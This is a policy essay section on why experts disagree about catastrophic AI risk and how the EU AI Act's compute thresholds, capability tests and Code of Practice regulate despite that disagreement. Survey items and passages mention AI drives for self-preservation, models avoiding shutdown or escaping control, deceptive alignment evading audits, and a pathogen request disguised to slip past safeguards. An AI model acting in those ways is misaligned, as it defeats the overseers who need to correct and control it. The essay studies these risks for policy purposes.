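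Field found a similar split among people who build AI. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 answered. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that people can switch off. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than like software. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with four statements, and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

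| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

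The groups barely differ on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but they disagree enormously about whether people could still switch it off. The shares of respondents who thought that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, 43 percent and 77 percent, add up to 120 percent, so at least roughly a fifth of respondents must have held both views. Holding both is sensible, but a survey that asked only for a probability would miss it.

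Field suspects that some of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

"Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (-0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The influence may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. There were only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship program, so their averages are rough.

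Disputes about mechanism belong mainly in the "lack of information" cell, and experiments can help with some of them. The 2023 project looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar evaluator would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would raise their estimates of the risk. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without such a demonstration.

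### How bad is bad enough

The survey of 272 experts that set a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is the largest of these studies and has by far the highest estimates. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

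If governments and companies took no new measures, the experts on average put 18 of the 24 risks at 10 percent or more for catastrophe. These are some of the means:

| Risk | No new measures (95% confidence interval) | With "pragmatic" measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
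| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

The tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35 percent, about a sixtieth of the top figure here. Definitions probably explain much of the difference. A catastrophe in the tournament had to kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. In the Delphi study, an infrastructure collapse that left several countries without power could count even if it killed nobody, and so could a total surveillance state. The Delphi study also surveyed different people, after three more years of AI progress, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap comes from the definition.

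The experts judged each risk separately, and the categories overlap, so one event could count under several of them. Eighteen risks above 10 percent therefore do not make at least one catastrophe nearly certain.

The confidence intervals look reassuringly narrow, but they describe the uncertainty of the average and not the range of opinion. A rough calculation recovers the range. The width of the interval depends on the standard deviation $s$ of the individual answers and on the number of raters $n$. Up to 120 experts rated dangerous capabilities, so

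$$s \approx \sqrt{n} \times \frac{26.4 - 16.9}{2 \times 1.96} \approx \sqrt{120} \times 2.42 \approx 27 \text{ percentage points}$$

The standard deviation is larger than the mean of 21.5, and nobody can answer below zero, so a minority of very high answers must be pulling the mean up. If four in five experts had said 8 percent and the rest had said 75 percent, the mean would be 21.4 percent and the standard deviation almost 27 points, close to the real values, though no one would have answered near 21 percent. The real answers were surely less tidy, but a headline such as "experts see a 21 percent chance" can still describe a view that few experts hold.

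Saeri and colleagues report that the typical expert expected "substantial" harm, which on their scale means up to 99 deaths or up to $100 million in losses, but experts split sharply on how likely a catastrophe is. The experts disagreed more about risks that have no historical record, such as misalignment and concentration of power, than about risks that have one, such as cybercrime.

Some of the disagreement about severity is about values, such as how many deaths would be as bad as the loss of democracy. Better data about AI would not settle that question. The Delphi scale gives "authoritarian lock-in" the same rating as a million deaths, but the study's text suggests that 100 million might be a closer match.

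### Whether rules would help, and which harms come first

When the Delphi experts imagined "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by governments and companies, their average estimates of severity fell for all 24 risks. This is the closest thing to agreement in the study's severity ratings and bears directly on regulation, but the scenario specified no particular measures. One expert may have pictured mandatory audits and another a voluntary code. The study also didn't examine which measures work or what they would cost.

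Expectations about regulation also affect the risk estimates. One argument for a low number in the tournament was that governments would regulate AI well enough to reduce the risk. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* likewise lists humanity's ability to coordinate and regulate among the points that divide the two camps. A low forecast may therefore depend partly on the expectation of good regulation, and using it to argue against regulating would undermine that assumption.

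Experts disagree even more visibly about priorities. Each Delphi participant could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8 percent of participants, followed by concentration of power (23.5 percent) and large-scale disinformation (22.1 percent). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5 percent. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th among these concerns but only 20th for severity, so experts don't seem to choose priorities by expected harm alone.

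Saeri and colleagues make much the same distinction as Douglas and Wildavsky. They regard disagreement about who is exposed to a risk as largely a matter of fact, which better evidence could resolve, and disagreement about who should be responsible for it as largely a matter of values. Yet their experts agreed fairly well about responsibility, which for most risks they assigned mainly to developers of general AI and to governments.

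People who disagree about how likely a threat is can still agree on how much priority to give it. Tournament participants were asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, despite the eightfold gap in their forecasts of extinction. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they had $50 billion to divide in a world with no existing efforts. Their ranking of the two threats by likelihood also depended on the severity of the harm. They gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4 percent chance and an AI catastrophe 2.13 percent, but thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

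### What months of argument changed

Discussion did little to narrow the disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side in the tournament had materially changed the other's views after four months, even with incentives to share their best arguments. In the 2023 project, the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31 hours over eight weeks. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, but many participants said the arguments were not the reason they changed their estimates.

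Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, since each group could summarize the other's case well. This also counts against Field's idea that unfamiliarity explains much of the skepticism. Field had respondents read a short passage on AI, usually a warning about its dangers, and found no clear effect on their beliefs, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

Events before 2030 won't necessarily bring the camps together either. For the median pair in the 2023 project, the gap was 22.7 percentage points, and learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would be expected to narrow it by 1.2 points, or about 5 percent. Several cruxes together might narrow it more, but the project couldn't estimate how much because the answers are likely to be related. The two groups also had mostly different cruxes. The concerned group's were about alignment research, while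 the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and displays of power-seeking by AI, so an experiment that persuaded one group might not persuade the other.

Karger and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may persist because people who forecast the distant future face little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome, so they can look for evidence that confirms what they already think. In the tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. Some participants have blamed fatigue, since the experts and superforecasters had already been working for months before they could argue with each other.

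One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This fits Douglas and Wildavsky's argument that people learn what to fear from the groups they belong to. It also shows a weakness in their grid, which treats research as the solution to a lack of information. Research solves that problem only if people agree on what counts as evidence, and the concerned group trusted long theoretical arguments that the skeptics considered a poor guide to the future.

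### Who counts as an expert

The studies used different criteria to choose experts. Field sought people with machine learning experience or a published paper. The Delphi study required at least two years in a relevant role, such as AI governance or safety, or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The Delphi criteria are a reasonable way to find people who can tell 24 risks apart, but they favor people who chose AI risk as a career, who may rate the risks higher than other experts would.

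Saeri and colleagues concede that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than those who don't. In the recruitment channels they could track, 163 of the 826 people invited took part. The panel included only nine people from leading AI companies. According to the tournament's full report, about 42 percent of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

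Selection could also bias the results the other way. People who build AI for a living have reasons not to dwell on catastrophe, just as people who find the idea silly are unlikely to study it. Field's industry respondents were the most inclined to call the risks overstated. Still, the concern persists in a broader group. Field reports that roughly 40 percent of respondents in the AI Impacts survey, which covers thousands of machine learning authors, gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10 percent.

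Some critics doubt that these forecasts should count as expertise. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that investors and technology leaders profit from promises about AGI that are too distant and vague to check. On this view, talk of existential danger helps sell the product by making it sound all-powerful and presenting private companies as humanity's guardians. This is a good reason to discount what a chief executive says about extinction, but a much weaker reason to discount what superforecasters and academics say, since most of them don't sell AI. The paper also doubts that AGI is technically feasible, a kind of doubt that has become less convincing over time.

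### Whose forecasts have held up

The tournament included short-run questions so that its organizers could later check who had been right. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI benchmarks:

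| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. If this were the only evidence, it would be a strong reason to trust the experts over the superforecasters about AI risk as well.

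Across all the questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they expect technology in general to advance quickly. This is only a guess, because the climate experts were mostly different people from the AI experts. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

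The institute then compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so a policymaker can't resolve the dispute by adopting the most accurate forecasters' estimates.

The underestimate of AI progress still matters a little, because the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk depended partly on how fast AI advances. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100, to 1 percent. By the group's own reasoning, a superforecaster who now considers AGI by 2070 likely should be near the higher figure. That would narrow the gap with the concerned group's 20 percent but leave most of it. The 2023 project also found that progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux, so someone can be very wrong about benchmarks and see no need to revise their view about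 extinction.

More questions resolve in 2030. In one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9 percent.

### Whether the numbers are fit for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use these probabilities at all. Their argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* has roughly these steps:

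1. A probability can come from past cases, from a model of how the event happens, or from personal judgment.
2. AI catastrophe has no suitable past cases and no reliable model, so only judgment is left.
3. A judgment deserves weight in policy only if the forecaster has shown skill at questions of that kind.
4. Nobody can show skill at forecasting rare or unprecedented events.
5. Governments should therefore not restrict people's freedom on the strength of such numbers.

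The second step is hard to dispute in its strict form. Tokson replies that each stage on the way to extinction has some precedent. Forecasters can base estimates on such precedents, but the 2023 project shows that precedents do little to settle the disagreement. One group used slow historical change and the other used the extinction of large mammals, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than 100.

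Arithmetic supports the fourth step. Forecasters usually receive a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1 percent chance, another gives it 0.01 percent, and it doesn't happen. Their scores differ by about 0.0001. On an everyday question about something that does happen, the scores for forecasts of 60 percent and 70 percent differ by 0.07, about 700 times as much. A forecaster can therefore do well in a tournament through good judgment about elections, while a hundredfold error about disasters barely changes their score.

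More data would help only slowly. To show with 95 percent confidence that events rated at 1 percent are rarer than that, a scorer would have to see about 300 of them in a row fail to happen. This figure comes from the formula Kalra and Paddock used for cars. The tournament had 38 resolved questions in total.

The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of forecaster. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who estimated the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. Superforecasters and AI experts would probably be less affected because they are more used to small probabilities, but the tournament did not test this.

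*A case for nuanced risk assessment* answers the third and fourth steps by arguing for keeping track of who predicts well. Others can score a forecast of "10 percent by 2030" along with many others, which they can't do with "there is a serious risk" because that statement can never be wrong. The paper also treats probabilities as a complement to scenario planning and qualitative predictions. This is a good case for asking experts for numbers. It is strongest for near-term questions, such as the ones the institute has scored, and weakest for extinction by 2100, because the score would arrive too late to be useful.

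The fifth step has drawn a different objection, which is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small or that restrictions on AI would do more harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor can still rely on their view that a liberal state must justify its restrictions, which no forecasting tournament could confirm or refute.

Saeri and colleagues write that under many risk frameworks, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable and would probably require mitigation. But they warn that their 10 percent line is only a reference level, and that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. The estimate for false information is 12.8 percent, with an interval from 8.9 to 18.1, so it could be on either side. A law that imposed duties on developers at exactly 10 percent would lead to court disputes over the wording of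 the questionnaire.

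## Risk-based rules and the estimates they need

Even regulators who call their work risk-based rarely write the probability of a disaster into law. Risk-based regulation sets duties in proportion to the estimated risk of an activity or product. Food inspectors, for example, spend most of their time on slaughterhouses with a history of contamination and little on clean ones. Fry traces the approach's popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when policy makers thought too many rules were burdening industry and wanted to regulate less where risk was low.

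If any kind of rule needs the agreed estimate or ranking in premise 2 of the argument from disagreement, it should be this one.

### Where the estimates enter

A risk-based regulator identifies the risks, estimates them, ranks them, sets a tolerable level and matches duties to the risk. Fry takes a very similar list from the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, and uses meat inspection in the EU as an example. The same steps look quite different for a frontier model:

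| Step | Contaminated meat | Catastrophe from a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Bacteria such as *Salmonella* make people ill | A model might help someone make a pathogen, or escape human control |
| Estimate | Laboratories test for the bacteria | Experts' estimates differ more than a hundredfold |
| Rank | Suspect animals and carcasses come first | Experts disagree about which harms come first |
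| Set a tolerable level | A limit on bacteria in samples | No agreed level |
| Match duties to risk | A further examination of suspect carcasses | Depends on whether a duty would reduce the risk |

Most skeptics can take part in identifying risks, because that step requires only that the harm be possible. The dispute over probabilities causes the most trouble at the second step, and that trouble carries over into the ranking.

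The tolerable level of risk is mainly a choice about values. Australia's financial regulator, another of Fry's examples, openly accepts that some institutions will fail and tries only to make failures less likely. This tolerance is sensible for banks because a government can compensate savers, whereas nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction.

The last step also requires an estimate of how much a duty would reduce the risk, which people who argue about the probability of catastrophe often forget.

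In practice, agreement is weaker than premise 2 suggests, even about the risks from bacteria. Fry notes that EU countries with the same food safety rules still measure and evaluate the risks quite differently.

### What a hundredfold disagreement changes

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a proposed rule would cut its probability by a tenth. Both figures are purely illustrative. For the probability, take the two medians from the 2023 forecasting project, 0.12 percent for the skeptics and 20 percent for the concerned group. The rule is worth the loss it can be expected to prevent,

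$$V = p \times e \times L$$

where $p$ is the probability of the catastrophe, $e$ is the share of that probability the rule removes, and $L$ is the loss. For the skeptics, the rule is worth 0.0012 × 0.1 × $10 trillion, or $1.2 billion. For the concerned group, it is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × $10 trillion, or $200 billion.

These values are 167 times apart, but the two camps would still vote the same way on many rules. A rule that costs $C$ breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is $C / (e \times L)$:

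| Cost of the rule | Break-even probability | Skeptics (0.12%) | Concerned (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0.05% | accept | accept |
| $10 billion | 1% | reject | accept |
| $100 billion | 10% | reject | accept |
| $500 billion | 50% | reject | reject |

A rule that made ten developers each spend $50 million on outside audits and reports would cost $0.5 billion in total, and both camps should support it. A halt of several years to frontier development might well cost more than $500 billion, and on these figures both should oppose it. They would disagree only about rules that cost between $1.2 billion and $200 billion. Both camps can support the audit rule without sharing an estimate, as long as they agree that the probability is above 0.05 percent.

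Two details of the example are unrealistic: one overstates the rule's value and the other understates it. The forecasts cover the years to 2100, so if the developers' costs recur every year, the skeptics' $1.2 billion must be spread over 77 years, which is only about $16 million a year. But the assumed loss of $10 trillion is less than a tenth of what the world produces in one year, and the forecasters were considering extinction or a permanent collapse. With a loss of $1,000 trillion, the rule would be worth about $1.6 billion a year even to the skeptics.

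A larger loss raises both ends of the contested range by the same factor, because the ratio between them depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. The method fails for someone who regards extinction as an unlimited loss, because any rule that reduces the risk at all is then worth any cost.

### When the camps also disagree about the rule

The two camps probably wouldn't both expect the rule to cut the risk by a tenth, as the example assumed. Someone in the concerned group who fears deceptive alignment might think auditors would miss it, and so expect mandatory audits to remove only a thousandth of the risk, which makes them worth $2 billion. A skeptic with more faith in testing might expect them to remove 30 percent, which makes them worth $3.6 billion. (These effects are also illustrative.) The skeptic would then pay more for the audits than the concerned person, who thinks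 catastrophe is 167 times as likely.

A rule could even raise the risk of catastrophe if it moved development to countries with weaker safeguards. The people most worried about catastrophe would then have the most reason to oppose the rule.

Some evidence suggests that experts agree at least on the direction of a measure's effect. In the survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, most experts agreed that outside audits before release would effectively reduce each type of risk, with agreement ranging from 62 to 87 percent. For incident reporting and the sharing of security information, the range was 70 to 91 percent.

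The size of the effect is much less certain. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected unspecified "pragmatic" measures to cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 44 percent, far more than a tenth.

Most experts seem willing to grant that inexpensive measures have at least a small positive effect, which is enough to justify them. Expensive measures are harder to justify because they require good estimates of both the probability of catastrophe and their effect on it, and no such estimates exist.

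### How the EU AI Act ranks without measuring

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the best-known risk-based law on AI. Its drafters avoided most of the work of estimating risk by sorting AI systems by use. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring and inferring workers' emotions, the latter with exceptions for medicine and safety. Systems for high-risk uses, which include hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, require an assessment before sale. Chatbots and a few other systems have to meet transparency rules. The tiers impose no duties on other systems.

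A program that ranks job applicants is in the high-risk tier because employment is on the list, however often it misjudges applicants. The provider must estimate how likely its system is to cause harm, including through foreseeable misuse. Providers can also claim an exemption if they document that a listed system poses no significant risk. The legislators therefore ranked whole categories by political judgment and left the estimates for individual products to the companies that sell them. Fry objects that such rankings reflect dominant views about whose interests matter most. This criticism is fair, but it would also apply to a ranking based on better numbers.

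Legislators can change the list quickly when a harm is already visible, because they do not need to estimate its probability. As "nudification" apps spread, the European Union banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the ban applies from 2 December 2026, less than five months after legislators adopted it.

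Sorting AI systems by use doesn't work for a model that has no particular use. The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, contained no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the text, and a single model could now suggest recipes, screen job applicants and explain chemical reactions. The European Parliament voted for duties on such models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn, but in December the negotiators agreed to give general-purpose models their own chapter.

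The chapter sets two levels of obligations. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Systemic risk is the Act's closest concept to catastrophic risk, but it is broader because it includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights and society.

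### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

To decide which models carry systemic risk, the legislators used a proxy threshold, a measurable quantity that triggers duties in place of a risk that nobody can measure. The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer does with decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

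$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about $1.02 \times 10^{25}$ operations, just over the threshold.

This threshold is practical because a developer can work out a model's training compute before training begins, and a regulator can check it roughly from the number of chips and how long they ran. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy could agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold, even though their estimates of the risk differ by about 99 percentage points.

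But compute measures how much calculation went into a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which gives the lawmakers' reasons, describes compute as just "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It also provides for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve, but the two most obvious reasons to change it would move it in opposite directions.

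One reason the AI Act's compute threshold may need to change is that developers keep using more compute. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies. CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above the threshold. All four are now well behind the most advanced models. If the threshold is meant to cover only the leading models, it should be raised.

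The other reason is that developers learn to reach the same level of ability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed halves every year. Two years after a model took $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, developers could match it with $10^{25}$, and soon afterward with an amount below the threshold. If that level of ability was dangerous the first time, it still is, so the threshold should go down.

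Whether to raise or lower the training-compute threshold depends on whether a model is dangerous because it is ahead of other models or because it can do certain things at all. The EU AI Act leans toward the first view, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Some models will always meet that definition, however safe or dangerous models are overall. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as $10^{25}$ floating-point operations.

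The count also excludes compute used after deployment, such as when a model works on a hard question for an hour. It does include fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data.

The Act can correct for some of this. A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses none, as Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law-firm blog, explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can operate. Compute is therefore a first screen, and the harder judgment is needed only in disputed cases. To accept that screen, people need to agree only that the biggest models deserve a closer look, which is a much weaker claim than any estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

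### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold is tied more directly to the danger because it triggers duties when a model can do something specified in advance, such as give substantial help to a novice trying to make a pathogen. Researchers can test for such help with a human uplift study, which compares the results of a group that attempts a related but harmless task with the model and a group that attempts it with only the internet.

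The main AI companies already had such thresholds in their own safety policies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under these policies, a model that reaches a certain level needs stronger safeguards before release.

The EU made this approach part of its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require developers who sign it to define tiers for each systemic risk in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Developers must always cover four risks:

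- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories also have to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, and they may use surveys and other developers' forecasts to do so.

A test can only show what the testers managed to get a model to do. If they phrase the tasks badly or give the model poor tools, they may conclude that it can't do something it can. The Code requires a safety margin partly for this reason, but lets the developer decide how large it should be.

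A capability threshold also measures what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. To get from "this model can help a novice make a pathogen" to an expected number of deaths, someone would have to estimate how many people would try, how many would get the materials, and how far the disease would spread. The threshold can be checked because it doesn't require these estimates, but without them two developers can agree on a test result and disagree completely about what it implies.

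Nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level is, and Mengesha argues that this makes cooperation harder. The evidence comes from laboratory games about climate change, in which players contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate. Mengesha sees the same weakness among AI developers, who have different ideas of unacceptable risk and can't see how the others would respond. Small groups playing for money are a loose analogy for companies, and a law can make everyone contribute, which the games didn't allow. But the problem does show up in company policy. Mengesha reports that Anthropic's proposals would allow required safeguards to be lowered if another developer crosses a threshold without them.

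### Defining the harm by its size

Another substitute is to define the harm by its size alone, without estimating its likelihood. Several US state laws set the threshold in deaths or dollars, while the AI Act refers to effects that can spread "at scale". Such a definition works well after the event. If an attack has shut down a hospital network, officials can count the deaths and the cost, then decide whether the developer had to report the attack or owes a penalty.

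The definition is of little help before an incident occurs. A developer who must guard against any incident that could kill 100 people has to judge whether a model could contribute to one, and experts disagree about that. Skeptics would say almost no model qualifies, while others would include every capable model.

Establishing whether AI contributed to a harm is also difficult. If a laboratory-made virus killed a million people, the size of the harm would be obvious, but investigators might never find out whether its makers had used an AI model or a textbook.

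### Tolerances from reactors and aircraft

Nuclear and aviation regulators write down how much risk they will accept. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a goal of at most one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. For airliners, any failure that could cause a crash with many deaths must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

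The aviation figure came from accident records. Serious accidents were happening about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

This calculation needs an accident rate and a reasonably complete list of failures. A regulator of general AI could not repeat it because neither exists for AI.

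Checking the figure is difficult even for aircraft, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate it by multiplying the failure probabilities of individual parts. If each of three hydraulic systems fails once in 1,000 hours, all three should fail in the same hour once in a billion hours, provided the failures are independent. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems at once, and more than 100 people died. Safeguards on an AI model are even less likely to be independent. A request for a pathogen disguised as a vaccine question may get past the model's training, the filter on its answers and the software that flags suspicious accounts.

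Suppose a government nevertheless borrowed the nuclear figure and allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of AI catastrophe per year. If the risk is spread evenly over 77 years, the skeptics' 0.12 percent is about 1 in 64,000 per year and the concerned group's 20 percent is about 1 in 345. AI would be well within the limit by the skeptics' estimate but far over it by the concerned group's. If the limit were one in a million, AI would exceed it by both estimates. As with the cost of a rule, the disagreement changes the result only within a certain range, here when the limit lies between the two estimates.

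The nuclear figure would be a very lax standard for extinction, though, because a core-damage accident ruins a reactor but may kill nobody, as at Three Mile Island in 1979. A government would also have to say whether the tolerance applies to the whole industry or to each developer, because ten developers that each pose a 1 in 10,000 risk together pose a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

### Letting developers decide what is acceptable

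The Code of Practice requires each developer to decide what level of risk is acceptable, rather than setting a number itself. The developer must justify the choice in a written framework and go ahead with a model only if the risks meet that standard. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withdraw it.

Developers must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but Samwald and colleagues accept estimates in words, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, as well as in numbers. If one company's safety team thought like the skeptics in the forecasting project and another's thought like the concerned group, both companies could sign the Code, test similar models in similar ways, and reach opposite conclusions about whether to release them, without either breaking a rule.

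So premise 2 is wrong about what it takes to write a rule. Without an agreed estimate or tolerance, the EU wrote one that includes every step of risk-based regulation. But each developer now settles the disagreement privately, and it comes up again when the Commission's AI Office has to judge whether a developer's reasons are good enough. Officials can check whether the tests were up to date, whether outside evaluators had access, and whether the company followed its own framework. They would find it much harder to reject a developer's claim that a catastrophe is "unlikely" without an estimate of their own.

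The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk requires deciding how much risk to accept. Under the Code, the company that wants to sell the model makes that decision, and most of the people who would bear the risk have no say. CSET points out that commercial interests could easily interfere with caution, and that recent reviews found acceptable risk levels "almost universally undefined" in developers' practice.

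CSET sees some protection in the requirement to set the criteria in advance, so that a company can't relax them just before a release. This protection is limited, since a developer may update its framework as long as it records what changed and why and gives the AI Office the new version. The public will often see none of this, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only under certain conditions.

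### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

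The European Union amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. It did so because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment did not change the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) notes.

The EU has not yet applied its rules on hiring tools, even though the harm from a biased tool is easy to describe and count. Its rules that deal with loss of control, where experts disagree most, are already in force. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect from the argument from disagreement. Part of the explanation is that the rules on general-purpose models require less work from the regulator. Frontier developers write much of the detail themselves, whereas someone else has to write detailed standards for hiring tools.

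The amendment also weakened one reason to sign the Code. CSET had expected signatories to be presumed to comply with the Act, but under the amending law the codes provide no such presumption. Most of the relevant developers have signed anyway, according to the European Commission (2026), though Meta refused in 2025.

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if these aren't enough. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. These requests are a fairly modest start and don't yet show whether the Office would overrule a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable.

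The EU AI Office may not have the staff to do that often. The new enforcement team has 38 people, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, who may well disagree among themselves about catastrophic risk.

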